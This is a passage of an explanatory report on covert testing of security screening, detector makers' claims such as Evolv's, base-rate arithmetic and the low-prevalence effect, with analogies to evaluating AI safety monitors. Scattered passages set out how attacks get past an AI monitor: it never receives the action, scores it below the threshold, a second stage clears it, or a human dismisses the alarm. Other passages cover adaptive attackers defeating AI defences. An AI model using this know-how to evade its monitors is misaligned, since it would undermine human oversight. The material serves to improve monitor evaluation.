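Most of the remedies GAO described came from TSA's Office of Inspection, which runs the agency's national testing team and redesigned its methods in 2016. Specialists at headquarters build every test item and hide it the same way each time. Testers have a detailed cover story for their trip and must wait a set period before testing the same airport again.

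The team gives the airport's senior TSA official almost no notice, tests several checkpoints at once, and leaves after the first round. Managers told GAO that once screeners at one checkpoint know about a test, nothing can reliably stop the news from spreading to the others. These precautions limit each trip to a small number of results. During the one visit GAO observed, the team ran four tests, two scenarios at each of two checkpoints.

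Statisticians calculate how many airports the random selection needs to include. They also design a separate form for each scenario, which might have fields for when the tester entered the checkpoint, whether the X-ray operator stopped the belt to look at the bag, and the brand of the machine. They check the data as it comes in so they can correct problems before the testing ends.

The team also decides before testing which results it will exclude, such as any test in which the screener has seen the same item before. Without such a rule, testers could discard results they disliked. Suppose screeners find 50 items out of 100, and an official then argues that ten of the misses were unfair. Dropping those ten raises the detection rate from 50% to 56%, and each exclusion might sound reasonable on its own.

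Every detection rate the team reports must come with a confidence interval, a range of true rates that would fit the results reasonably well. Readers can then tell a real change from one that chance could easily have produced.

The team tested six scenarios in fiscal years 2016 and 2017. GAO reviewed the two reports that the team had finished under these rules and judged the results to be of good quality, based on the team's methods. TSA had discovered the problem with the local tests by having strangers repeat them, but GAO did not do this with the team's tests.

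Repeating a test also can't show that it is the wrong test. Security Operations chose scenarios mainly by its managers' professional judgment and did not consult TSA's formal risk assessments. The 2016 assessment included 20 attack scenarios involving the lanes for passengers whom TSA considers low-risk, but only one of the 30 scenarios that Security Operations tested in fiscal year 2017 involved those lanes. The headquarters teams drew their scenarios from the same 30, so the omission would have remained even if the two kinds of team had agreed perfectly. In April 2019 TSA began choosing scenarios with a tool that combines several risk assessments, and in June GAO told Congress that this met its recommendation.

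### "Human factor"

A test that ends in a miss is most useful if it also shows the cause, because an untrained screener, a faulty scanner and a badly written procedure each need a different fix. Testers at airports and federal buildings had trouble recording the causes of misses.

From 2016, Security Operations had its testers enter each failure in a database. They recorded the task, such as reading an X-ray image, and the step that went wrong. They then chose a root cause from three categories: the screener didn't know what to do, tried to follow the procedure but did it incorrectly, or didn't treat the step as important enough.

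The headquarters testers whom GAO observed chose the same category for most failures, and said they picked it by default after ruling out the other two. The name of that category remains secret. A 2017 evaluation by the DHS Science and Technology Directorate found that testers were unclear about what the categories meant. TSA started writing better guidance, then suspended the work because it was moving the testing programme to another office.

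In all three categories, the cause lies with the screener. This suited a programme that Security Operations had designed to test only people, but it left no obvious place to record a faulty machine. Yet the inspector general had partly blamed equipment for the misses reported in 2015.

The records from federal buildings were even vaguer. GAO reviewed 488 covert tests by the Federal Protective Service and found that testers had entered "human factor" as the reason for failure in more than 80% of cases, "training/process/technique" in about 15%, "equipment" in 1% and "policy/post orders" in 0.4%. Guards had missed the item in only about half of the tests, so testers had apparently entered a reason for failure for many tests that guards passed. Testers had also recorded similar outcomes differently, some as passes and some as failures.

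The written accounts of these tests were often more informative than the labels. In several cases marked "human factor", the account described an equipment problem or a guard who had not done a second search properly. In others, the guard had found the item but not notified officials. Anyone who counted only the labels would have concluded that equipment was almost never to blame.

The vague labels also gave the guards' employers little help in choosing a remedy. Among guards who missed a simulated bomb, some received training in detecting explosives, others received training in screening sensitive areas of the body, and others had to repeat the whole course on prohibited items. Officials said a company might choose a course just because it was already scheduled. Since August 2023 the Federal Protective Service has had to approve each company's plan for correcting a failure, but GAO's data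 end too soon to show whether this helped.

Better records helped TSA improve detection. In early 2016 it analysed results from its own covert tests and the inspector general's, and found that X-ray operators struggled with certain categories of objects. It then tested a procedure in which passengers take larger electronic devices out of their bags, which gives operators a clearer image. Detection improved in the trial, and TSA adopted the procedure nationwide. More training might not have helped much, because part of the difficulty was the time and concentration needed to read cluttered images.

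Missed attacks on an AI monitor need the same kind of record. The monitor may never have received the harmful action, or may have scored it below the threshold. A slower second stage may have cleared it after the first stage flagged it, or a human reviewer may have dismissed the alarm. Recording only that the monitor missed the attack would not distinguish these four failures, and a better model would help with only some of them.

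TSA also tests X-ray operators by projecting images of fictional threats onto scans of real bags, and it uses the results to find images that have become too easy or are unrealistically hard. According to GAO, nearly 14% of airports submitted no results to headquarters in all of fiscal year 2013. Some of their new machines could not run the software, and some older ones could not send the data automatically. TSA was therefore adjusting the test's difficulty without knowing how operators at those airports had done.

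### Weaknesses without owners

Even when a test is reliable and the cause of a failure is well recorded, the test achieves little if nobody acts on the result. Until 2016, TSA headquarters sent airports a national report on covert tests every six months, with recommendations. It neither required airports to follow the recommendations nor tracked whether they had. After GAO criticised this, TSA described a new process in which airports submit a plan after a failure and headquarters reassesses them 30 to 60 days later.

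The national testing team could find weaknesses but had no authority to make other offices fix them. In 2015, TSA set up a central process that was meant to assign each weakness to an office that would lead the repair. The team submitted nine weaknesses, only three of which directly concerned checkpoints or checked bags. GAO found that, by September 2018, no repair made through the process had formally resolved any of the nine. TSA had closed one after two years because the office concerned had changed its policy in response to the team's early findings. Three others had waited four, five and seven months to be assigned to an office.

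The team helped other offices put temporary measures in place for some of these weaknesses, including guidance for airports where explosives specialists had been using screening equipment incorrectly. TSA officials pointed out that some repairs needed new technology and the cooperation of several offices. But two repairs had stalled for more than two years, partly because of changes in leadership or staff, and the process had no deadlines that would have made the delays obvious.

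GAO told Congress that the remaining eight had been open for 13 to 39 months by June 2019. That month, TSA gave GAO a revised charter with time limits for steps such as assigning an owner.

TSA already had evidence of serious failures while its airports were still reporting inflated detection rates. Roth, the inspector general, said the 2015 failures were "not a surprise to TSA", given its own internal results, according to Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*.

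Roth (2015) testified that the Secretary of Homeland Security summoned TSA's senior leaders within 24 hours of receiving the preliminary results. In separate testimony to the Senate, Roth said he hoped the days of TSA "simply ignoring" audit findings were ending.

### The 2025 airport audit

Ten years later, a new round of the inspector general's covert tests led to a much slower response. On August 26, 2025, Inspector General Joseph Cuffari sent Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, an urgent letter about a significant finding. The date comes from *Duckworth Demands DHS Rescind Noem's Reckless 'Shoes On' Airport Screening Policy*, from Senator Tammy Duckworth's office. In July, Noem had begun allowing passengers to keep their shoes on at checkpoints, and the auditors questioned whether screening technology was ready for the change.

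CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, published in late March 2026, reports from Cuffari's letters that the department then classified a key finding as Top Secret. In a memorandum of September 18, the department limited access to 13 people whom Noem had designated: three members of Congress, two of the inspector general's staff, seven department employees and one person in the Executive Office of the President. Nobody from TSA's leadership was on the list, and sharing the finding with anyone else required Noem's written permission.

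Cuffari asked Noem to lift the restriction so that his office could discuss the finding with the agency that would have to fix the problem. He issued the final report on November 1. The department had 90 days to say whether it agreed and what it would do, but it missed the deadline. He wrote again in December, February and March, and on March 4 he told TSA's acting head, Ha Nguyen McNeill, that he had received no such information, "written or oral".

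Noem, however, told lawmakers under oath that the department had already implemented "all of the recommendations". Raw Story, summarising a Wall Street Journal article, reported that her office denied blocking the report in the way the newspaper described and said the department had acted to fix the weaknesses. The department may have made repairs without telling the inspector general, but his office had received no evidence of any, and without evidence neither he nor Congress could judge whether they worked.

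TSA may also have had more access than the list of 13 suggests. In a letter to McNeill about seven months after the August warning, Duckworth noted that McNeill had testified to reading the final report in November 2025 and agreeing with its recommendations. McNeill may have received special permission, or the final report may have circulated more widely than the Top Secret finding. Either way, one leader's access would not have let the inspector general's staff work through the finding with TSA's engineers and trainers.

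President Trump announced Noem's dismissal on March 5, and Markwayne Mullin took over as Secretary later that month. Duckworth's letter shows that the shoe policy was still in force after the announcement and TSA had not yet sent its formal response. Duckworth, a Democrat, demanded that TSA withdraw the policy until it had fixed the problem and the inspector general had tested the fix.

### What secrecy protects and what it costs

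There are good reasons to keep some test results secret. A detailed report on an unrepaired weakness would inform any adversary who read it. Descriptions of testers ruin future tests, as the message on TSA's network showed. Even a detection rate alone could help an attacker choose between targets, though much less than a description of what got through.

None of these reasons applies to the people who have to fix the problem. TSA already had ways to share secret results with them. In 2018 it sent airport security heads a monthly classified report on covert tests and discussed the results with them on classified calls. A Top Secret finding would have needed tighter handling, but that need not mean keeping it from the entire leadership of the agency responsible.

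Secrecy also makes it harder to tell whether officials are protecting the public or themselves. POGO, a group that monitors the US government, reported that an inspector general had accused TSA in an earlier audit of "abusing its stewardship" of a label for sensitive information. Outsiders can't tell whether that happened in 2025, because the evidence is in the restricted report. This uncertainty would also hurt an honest department, which would find it just as hard to clear its name.

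Auditors have found ways to publish some of their findings. According to HSToday, the inspector general's unclassified summary of covert tests of checked-bag screening named the broad areas of weakness and stated that TSA had agreed to all three recommendations, but withheld the recommendations themselves. GAO's account of the nine unresolved weaknesses is more useful because it shows how long each repair had been waiting and whether anyone was in charge of it, while revealing almost nothing that would help an attacker.

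## Manufacturers' claims compared with independent trials and field use

Covert tests score a whole security checkpoint, so they seldom show how much of the result is due to the detector. Buyers have to judge the detector alone, usually before any covert test and often with little evidence beyond the manufacturer's claims. Several US agencies and school districts bought or tried detectors that performed worse in use than they had been led to expect, and the reasons differed from case to case.

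### Four levels of evidence

Evidence about a detector comes from four settings, which form a rough ladder from the most controlled to the most realistic:

| Level | Who chooses the test items and settings | What it can measure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's own test | The maker | Whether the detector can work at all | Items and places the maker overlooked or avoided |
| Laboratory certification | An outside laboratory, following a written standard | Detection and false alarm rates for a fixed list of threats | Crowds, dirt, tired staff, threats not on the list |
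| Operational trial | The buyer or an independent tester, at a working site | Both rates with real staff and real traffic | Rare conditions and years of wear |
| Field use | The buyer chooses the settings, and nobody plants items | False alarms, finds, cost and delay | Most of the threats that got through |

Field use is the most realistic level, but nobody knows how many items got through, as with the federal guards' count of prohibited items. An operational trial addresses this by adding test items to the real crowd.

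For AI monitors, the first level is roughly a developer's own benchmark, and the second is an outside evaluator's standard test set. Apollo Research came close to the third by testing Anthropic's monitor on records of real coding sessions.

### Hand-held "bomb detectors" and blind trials

In the 2000s, security forces in Iraq, Thailand and other countries searched for bombs with hand-held devices that consisted mainly of a swivelling antenna on a grip. The sellers said the antenna would point towards explosives, even at a distance. In 2002 Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, ran a blind trial of one such device, the MOLE, and found it did no better than chance. The sellers of two similar devices were convicted of fraud in English courts in 2013.

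In a blind trial of an explosives detector, someone hides explosive in one of several identical boxes, picked at random, and leaves before the operator arrives, so nobody in the room knows which box holds it. With four boxes and 20 rounds, an operator who guesses will be right about five times, and will be right ten or more times in only about one trial in 70. A device that works as advertised should easily do better than guessing.

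The trial has to be blind because a slight tilt of the hand swings the antenna. An operator who knows where the explosive is can steer the antenna towards it without meaning to, so a sales demonstration may look like perfect detection.

Guards can use a bomb detector for years without discovering that it doesn't work. Almost no car at a checkpoint contains a bomb, so a device that never signaled one would be right about nearly every car. Guards would see thousands of apparently correct results and, now and then, a missed bomb that they could blame on operator error.

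People who grade AI monitors should not know which session contains the planted attack, because a grader who knows may count a vague warning as a successful detection.

### Radiation detectors tuned on the test materials

US ports screen cargo for smuggled nuclear material by driving it between radiation detectors. The older type detects radiation without identifying the source, so it is also set off by harmless cargo that is naturally radioactive, such as ceramics and cat litter. In the mid-2000s the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) planned to buy a much more expensive type, whose software compares the energies of the incoming radiation with known patterns. This should let it distinguish uranium from harmless materials.

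The department's nuclear detection office tested the new detectors in Nevada in 2007. In September of that year, GAO told Congress that the test methods were biased. Before the formal tests, the office had made many preliminary runs with almost all the materials and combinations of materials that it would later use. It then let the makers collect the data and adjust their systems to identify those materials. The makers would not be able to adjust their systems to a smuggler's materials in advance. The office disputed that its tests were biased.

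Some practice before a trial is legitimate. A manufacturer needs samples to calibrate a detector, and a dry run can expose a loose cable before it ruins a week of testing. Practice becomes a problem when it uses the same materials as the trial.

Suppose that a share *s* of the test items are ones the maker has practised on. The detector identifies a share *p* of those and a share *n* of new items. Its test score is

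*s* × *p* + (1 − *s*) × *n*

Suppose 90% of the items in a test are of known types, and the detector identifies 95% of those. Its overall score is 85.5% if it misses every new item and 95.5% if it identifies them all. The buyer mostly wants to know the detection rate on new items, because smugglers choose their own materials, but that rate can change the score by only ten points. Two makers' detectors could both score around 90% even if one is much better at identifying new items.

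Test results for a detector tuned on its own test items give a buyer little information, even if nobody cheated and every recorded result is accurate. Adding more runs with the same materials makes the estimate of *p* more precise but leaves *n* as uncertain as before.

To keep manufacturers from tuning their products to the test, testers can give them one set of items to tune on and then use a second set that the manufacturers have never seen, preferably built by different people. Once manufacturers have seen their results on the second set and adjusted their products, it is no longer an independent test.

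DHS ran a stricter round of tests in 2008. GAO reported that the new detectors did better than the old ones under the conditions in the department's guidance, but that the advantage shrank when testers changed those conditions slightly. The department gave up its plan to deploy them widely in 2011.

A developer can tune an AI monitor to its test items without intending to. If engineers rewrite the monitor's instructions after each run and keep the version with the best score, they are fitting it to those attacks. Apollo's second test of Anthropic's monitor added unseen attacks, which guard against this. But they don't show how the monitor would do against an attacker who studies it and adapts. Published AI defences have failed that kind of test after doing well on fixed attacks.

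### Skipping the operational trial

An explosive trace portal is a booth that blows puffs of air at a passenger and analyses the particles that come loose. TSA began putting them in airports in the mid-2000s, stopped the rollout in 2006 and later withdrew them. GAO reported in 2009 that tests in 2004 and 2005 had suggested that earlier models were unreliable, and that TSA deployed the models it bought without first testing them in working airports. The portals broke down often and were expensive to maintain. Airport air is dirtier and more humid than laboratory air, which is a serious problem for a machine that samples air.

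TSA officials told GAO that they wanted to respond quickly to the threat of suicide bombers after attacks on Russian airliners in 2004. Urgency can justify buying equipment before the evidence is complete, but it does not explain buying so many portals at once. Installing a few at two or three airports would have shown the maintenance problem for much less money.

Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania ran a trial of Wi-AI, a CurvePoint system that looks for concealed weapons by analyzing how people and objects disturb Wi-Fi signals. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports that the system repeatedly confused weapons with binders, metal water bottles and battery packs. The school had hoped for 95% accuracy, but the superintendent said the system was "not near 95%". The district switched it off and will get a refund. It still has its previous walk-through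 detector.

The 95% target was poor, though. Accuracy normally means the share of all cases that a detector classifies correctly, and weapons are rare. If one student in 10,000 carries a weapon, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99.99% accurate but finds no weapons. The school needed separate targets for weapons found and harmless students stopped.

### Evolv's advertised performance

The best-documented gap between a manufacturer's claims and performance in use concerns Evolv Technology, a Massachusetts company whose Express scanner screens people entering schools, stadiums and hospitals. People walk through without stopping or emptying their pockets. The scanner uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to sense the size, shape and composition of the objects they carry, and software flags those that resemble weapons.

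In November 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Evolv of making false claims about its Express scanner. According to the complaint, Evolv said the scanner would detect all weapons, ignore harmless personal items, work faster and more accurately than metal detectors, and cut labour costs by 70%. School systems made up half of Evolv's business, and its scanners were in more than 800 schools.

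In the FTC's main example, a student brought a seven-inch knife past a scanner in October 2022, and the knife was used to stab another student. School officials then raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate went to 50%. In 2023 Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting meant to find more knives, but warned customers that it would still miss some, would cause more false alarms and might require more staff. Evolv also advised schools to add conveyor belts so staff could divert harmless items by hand, which would make the system more like the cheaper metal detectors it was supposed to improve on.

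The Intercept (2023) describes what is probably the same school system, in Utica, New York, which had spent $4 million on scanners for 13 schools. At a parents' night, a law enforcement officer walked through a scanner twice with his service revolver, and it didn't react either time. These two accidental covert trials are too few to establish a detection rate, but even one miss refutes a promise to detect everything. Evolv's chief executive at the time, Peter George, had repeatedly said that the scanner looked for the signatures of "all the guns, all the bombs, and all the large tactical knives".

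Evolv advertised testing by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security as validation by a "fully independent third party". *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) summarises the FTC's allegation that Evolv had helped to design the experiment, worked with the centre to remove negative information from the test report, and sponsored lunches at its conferences. If the allegation is right, a buyer who thought the report was an outside operational trial was reading something much closer to the maker's own test. A published figure doesn't show who chose the test items or which results the authors cut.

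No court ruled on these allegations, because Evolv settled. In the settlement, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), Evolv neither admits nor denies them. A judge signed the order on 5 December 2024. It bars Evolv from making claims about detection, false alarms, speed, labour costs or test results unless the company has evidence to support them. The evidence must come from qualified people working objectively, with methods that their profession accepts as accurate.

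The order's requirement is a sensible minimum for advertising, but a security buyer needs more. It doesn't specify what kind of adversary the tests must include, so a careful static test might well satisfy it.

The order also let certain schools cancel their contracts. It excluded any that had run a pilot of at least 30 days before buying, presumably because those schools had seen how the scanner performed.

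Evolv (2024) disagreed with the allegations, described the case as one about "past marketing language", and said the FTC had not challenged the product's core effectiveness. This is true in that the order neither bans the scanner nor makes any finding about how well it works. But the marketing in question was about the scanner's performance, and the complaint, as Ferguson summarises it, alleged that at average settings the scanner failed to detect guns and knives reliably.

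The company has kept growing. Evolv (2025) announced that 60 of the 65 school customers entitled to cancel had kept their contracts and four of them had added scanners. SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026) reports 70 new customers in the second quarter of 2026. Evolv also cites a federal designation under the SAFETY Act, which limits a maker's liability if terrorists attack a site using its product. The designation involves a government review, but it does not give buyers a detection rate.

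Renewals show that most customers were satisfied, or at least not dissatisfied enough to switch. They are weak evidence of how well a system detects threats, because school staff see false alarms every morning but rarely learn of a miss.

Counts of weapons found are similarly limited because they leave out the weapons that scanners miss. Evolv scanners at schools in Rockford, Illinois, found five knives and repeatedly flagged laptops, according to data NBC Chicago obtained from the schools, but the district had no way to know how many knives the scanners had missed. When Louisville's schools approved $11.7 million for two years of Evolv scanners in 2023, Roldan (2023) reported for the local public radio station that nobody had independently tested the system's effectiveness.

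### The New York subway pilot and the base rate

In the summer of 2024, New York City tried Evolv's scanners at 20 subway stations for 30 days. CBS News reported that Mayor Eric Adams expected every turnstile would one day be able to tell whether someone was carrying a gun. According to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*, the police said in a four-sentence statement that 2,749 scans had produced 118 false alarms, 12 knives and no guns. They declined to say whether the knives were illegal or were tools that riders may carry.

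These counts produced two very different error rates. The police divided the 118 false alarms by all 2,749 scans and reported 4.29%. A commentary published by Roosevelt House, a public policy institute at Hunter College, divided them by the 130 alarms and got about 90%. Both calculations are correct. The police figure is close to the false alarm rate, while the commentary's figure is the share of alarms that were false. A rider might care more about the first, and an officer who has to answer the alarms will care more about the second. If all 12 knives were legal tools, none of the 130 alarms led to anything illegal.

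The 50% false alarm rate in the FTC's case is ambiguous in the same way. The announcement does not define the rate, which could mean that the system stopped half of all students or that half of its alarms were false. The first would be much worse.

A low false alarm rate can go with mostly false alarms because there are so many more harmless people than armed ones. Let *b* be the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate. The share of alarms that are real is

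*b* × *d* ÷ (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

The pilot suggests that *f* is about 4.3%. It gives no value for *d*, so suppose that the scanner finds 90% of guns. For a million riders, the results depend on how many carry one:

| Riders carrying a gun | Guns found | False alarms | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 42,570 | about 1 in 6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 42,957 | 1 in 49 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 42,996 | 1 in 479 |
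| 1 in 100,000 | 9 | 43,000 | 1 in 4,779 |

The scanner is equally good in every row, and the number of false alarms hardly changes. Only the number of guns falls.

When threats are rare, the share of alarms that are real depends largely on the false alarm rate. In the row for 1 in 10,000, a scanner that found every gun would raise that share only from 1 in 479 to 1 in 431, while cutting the false alarm rate to a tenth would raise it to 1 in 49.

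The share of subway riders carrying guns is unknown but surely low. The system carries almost 4 million riders a day, and Vital City's *Subway Gun Scanners* estimated that wide use of the scanners would remove only a couple of dozen guns. Scanning every rider once at the pilot's false alarm rate would produce roughly 170,000 false alarms a day.

The pilot was far too small to show that the scanners had failed, though critics treated the absence of guns as proof. If 1 rider in 10,000 carried a gun, a perfect scanner would find none in 2,749 scans about three times out of four. The result also doesn't show that the scanners work. The police published no results for test items sent through the scanners, so a detection rate can't be calculated from their statement. Adams had said "several thousand tests" proved the scanners effective, but according to Vital City, the city gave no details of them.

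The pilot also revealed almost nothing about speed. Evolv has advertised up to 3,600 people an hour, and at that rate one scanner could have done the whole month's scans in about 46 minutes. The police did not publish how long each scan took, how many officers it needed or how many riders refused.

The same arithmetic applies to AI monitors. Anthropic's slower second pass cut the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4% but increased misses. If the monitor's published error rates held in traffic where 1 action in 10,000 was dangerous, about 1 in 49 alarms would be real with the second pass, compared with about 1 in 910 without it. If a developer reported only the miss rate, the second pass would appear to make the monitor worse.

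### Baggage screening after $550 million

Equipment can also perform poorly long after a buyer has accepted it. In September 2014 the DHS inspector general's office finished covert tests of checked-bag screening. Roth told Congress that the office found no improvement since its 2009 report, although the government had spent more than $550 million in the meantime.

He testified that both people and technology were to blame. He also explained that nobody could say how much each contributed, because TSA had no process for finding the cause when equipment failed a test and no means of its own to check whether the machines in airports still met the detection standard. Certification shows only that a machine met the standard in a laboratory, so a particular machine may no longer meet it after five years in a baggage hall.

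The finding of no improvement is based on classified results. If the 2014 tests were harder than the 2009 ones, they could have hidden an improvement in screening. TSA could not answer that objection with data because it had not regularly checked its deployed machines.

A static test, which runs the same items through the same machine every month, is the right way to check for drift, because a falling score is a clear sign that the machine has changed. Operators of AI monitors could do the same with a fixed set of old attacks, especially after they update the monitor or the model being monitored. They would need to keep this check separate from any estimate of the evasion rate, because everyone involved will soon know the attacks, and a static test reveals little about a clever adversary.

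### What the makers say in reply

Manufacturers often say that a trial took place under conditions they did not control. Two weeks before Adams announced the subway plan, George told investors that subways were not a good use for the scanners because of "interference with the railways", according to Techdirt's *Gun Detection Tech The Gun Detection Tech Firm Said Wouldn’t Work*. CurvePoint's chief executive blamed "environmental challenges" for the results at Hempfield and said the school had been a test site, not a working deployment.

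The objection is stronger when the maker raises it before the trial, as George did. The city had reason to expect problems underground, and the pilot's false alarm rate may not apply to a stadium gate. An explanation offered after a bad result is harder to assess, because almost any building contains something that could interfere with a sensor. Even a valid explanation doesn't make the detector suitable for the place where it failed. If makers listed the conditions under which their figures hold, buyers could check whether their site meets them.

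A second reply is that customers choose the threshold. Evolv says on its page for schools that the number of people its system can screen depends on each venue's sensitivity settings and on how staff resolve alarms. In *States Push AI Weapons Detection as Part of School Safety* (Blad, 2026), the school safety consultant Kenneth Trump says schools can turn the sensitivity down to reduce false alarms, but then they risk missing guns and knives. It is unfair to blame a manufacturer for a miss at a setting it advised against.

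Customers can only choose among the settings the machine offers. Suppose that each alarm takes a guard 30 seconds to resolve. At 3,600 people an hour and a 4.3% false alarm rate, there are about 155 false alarms an hour, which two guards can handle. At a 50% rate there are 1,800, which would need 15 guards. If a maker advertises the speed of the first setting and the detection rate of a more sensitive one, no single setting delivers both. Buyers should ask for the false alarm rate, the miss rate and the speed at each setting they might use.

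Schools also tend to change detector settings after an incident, without new test results. On 16 October 2026, a student carried a loaded gun into Kalamazoo Central High School in Michigan. The superintendent said video showed that the detector had not alarmed, and the district raised the sensitivity of its detectors (Arney, 2026, *Weapon detector sensitivity increased at Kalamazoo Public Schools*). Arney's report does not name the maker. The change will probably produce more false alarms. The district could carry a similar unloaded gun through the detector at the old and new settings to find out, in an afternoon, whether the change would have caught the student's gun.

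The third reply is that detection rates don't measure deterrence. Some school administrators told Education Week (2023) that scanners had deterred students and reduced reports of weapons. The point is sound in principle. Suppose 100 students would bring a weapon to an unguarded school, but 60 of them leave it at home because of a scanner. If the scanner catches half of the remaining 40 weapons, 20 get in. It has then kept out 80% of the weapons with a detection rate of 50%.

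It is hard to find out whether the 60 exist. Reports of weapons may fall because fewer students carry them, or because the scanner misses them and staff have stopped looking elsewhere. Random bag searches inside the building, before and after installation and at similar schools without scanners, would help to show which. Students who still carry weapons may also be the most determined and best informed, so the scanner could detect them much less often than it detects careless carriers.

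Some people who seem deterred will go around the detector. Fortune's *New Yorkers immediately protest new AI based weapons detectors on subways* (2024) notes that anyone with a gun could walk to another entrance or a nearby station. The pilot's counts would not include that rider, who would still bring the gun onto the train.

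## Experiments on the people who review alarms

An alarm is useful only if someone responds to it correctly. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* describes how airport security officers decide within seconds whether a bag needs a further search. When a detector raises alarms and a person reviews them, the system catches a threat only if the detector flags it and the reviewer recognises it. If the detector flags 90% of threats and the reviewer recognises 70% of those, the system catches 63%. With the same reviewer, even a perfect detector would raise that only to 70%.

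Psychologists have found that the reviewer's 70% figure depends heavily on how often the reviewer comes across a real threat.

### Why people miss rare targets

In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that imitated luggage X-rays. Each volunteer judged a few hundred pictures in which tools were common and about 2,000 in which they were rare, because a shorter test would have contained too few of the rare tools. The volunteers missed about 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this rise in misses at a low base rate the low-prevalence effect. The volunteers also raised fewer false alarms when tools were rare.

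Those volunteers were amateurs with little at stake, but experts show the same pattern. According to *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases*, researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases were cancers. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) reports that radiologists missed about 30% of the planted cancers in ordinary work, more than double the miss rate in the later session. Both settings used the same cases, so harder images cannot explain the gap. But the radiologists may have behaved differently in the later session because no patient was waiting for a result.

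In a 2013 study, Wolfe and other colleagues had 125 newly trained US airport screeners search simulated bags. They too found a larger share of the threats when half the bags contained one than when 5% or fewer did.

Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of such judgements, explains much of this by a change in how much evidence people want before they answer "present". Suppose each picture gives the searcher an impression of some strength. Across harmless pictures the strength averages 0, across pictures with a target it averages *m*, and in both cases it follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The searcher answers "present" whenever the strength exceeds a criterion *c*. If *b* is the base rate and both kinds of error are equally bad, the criterion that produces the fewest errors is

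*c* = *m* ÷ 2 + ln((1 − *b*) ÷ *b*) ÷ *m*

With *m* set at 2, the formula gives these results:

| Pictures with a target | Best criterion | Targets missed | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1.0 | 16% | 16% |
| 1 in 10 | 2.1 | 54% | 1.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 3.3 | 90% | 0.05% |

A searcher who only wanted to make as few mistakes as possible would therefore miss nine out of ten rare targets. Wolfe's volunteers shifted in the same direction, though less far. This policy is bad at a checkpoint because a missed bomb is far worse than an unnecessary bag search. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion for targets that appear once in 100 pictures goes back to 1.0.

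The criterion also shifts toward answering "present" when targets are common. *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (Schneier, 2010) reprints the abstract of an experiment in which false alarms rose when 98% of simulated bags contained a target. The searchers did not give their frequent "present" answers any faster, which counts against the idea that people make these errors simply by rushing their most common answer.

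People also stop looking sooner when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of eye-tracking research, describes searchers who looked at fewer objects in each picture and answered "absent" more quickly. But Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, compared 60 people's searches at 10% and 50% prevalence and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. Some misses may also happen because people have pressed the "absent" key so often that they press it again before they have finished thinking.

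Most attempts to remove the effect have failed. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried seven remedies in 2007, including making people answer more slowly and having them search in pairs. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback after each answer, helped people detect rare ones, but they also increased false alarms.

A type of target can be rare even when targets in general are not. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players look for 78 kinds of illegal item in luggage. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of items from the 30 kinds that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to see. If rarity explains most of the gap, an adversary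 gains by using an item that reviewers rarely see, even if they find other threats every day.

### Threat image projection

Airports see few real threats, so they create fictional ones. Threat image projection merges a pre-recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. The software chooses the threat's position and angle and adjusts its colour and brightness to suit whatever overlaps it. A screener who reports the threat immediately learns that it was fictional. The system records each answer and calculates the screener's hit rate, the share of projected threats the screener detects.

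The system makes threats seem more common and gives screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never receive, which should keep them alert. It also measures how well they detect threats. Under European Union rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass an image test before they return to work. GAO describes a similar rule in the United States, where airport security heads check the results monthly against a secret target. However, TSA's national records have been incomplete.

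Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for the first purpose in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. They asked students to find a letter T among L-like shapes, with a T in 10% of displays. For some students, the researchers scattered 50 extra displays among the 250 real ones. Each extra display contained a T, and students received feedback after answering. These students found more of the real Ts than they did in a block without the extra displays, and their false alarm rate did not rise.

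The improvement was limited to the kinds of target that the researchers planted. In a second experiment, 160 students looked for either a T or an O. When every planted target was a T, the students got better at finding Ts but not Os, and the reverse held when every planted target was an O. Eye tracking in a third experiment suggested why. Planted targets led people to look first at shapes that resembled the letter they had been seeing most often, but did not lead them to examine more of the display.

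These experiments may exaggerate the problem, because an O differs from a T more than one handgun differs from another. In the 2007 experiments, Wolfe's group used different guns and knives for the planted and the real targets, and the practice still helped. Training studies are less encouraging. In *Visual Skills in Airport-Security Screening*, McCarley, Kramer and colleagues gave volunteers five sessions of searching for knives in X-ray images. The volunteers became better at recognising knives but did not scan the bags more effectively. The gains did not carry over when the researchers changed the size of the knives, according to Innovations Report's *Airport baggage screeners may need continuing education, study indicates*.

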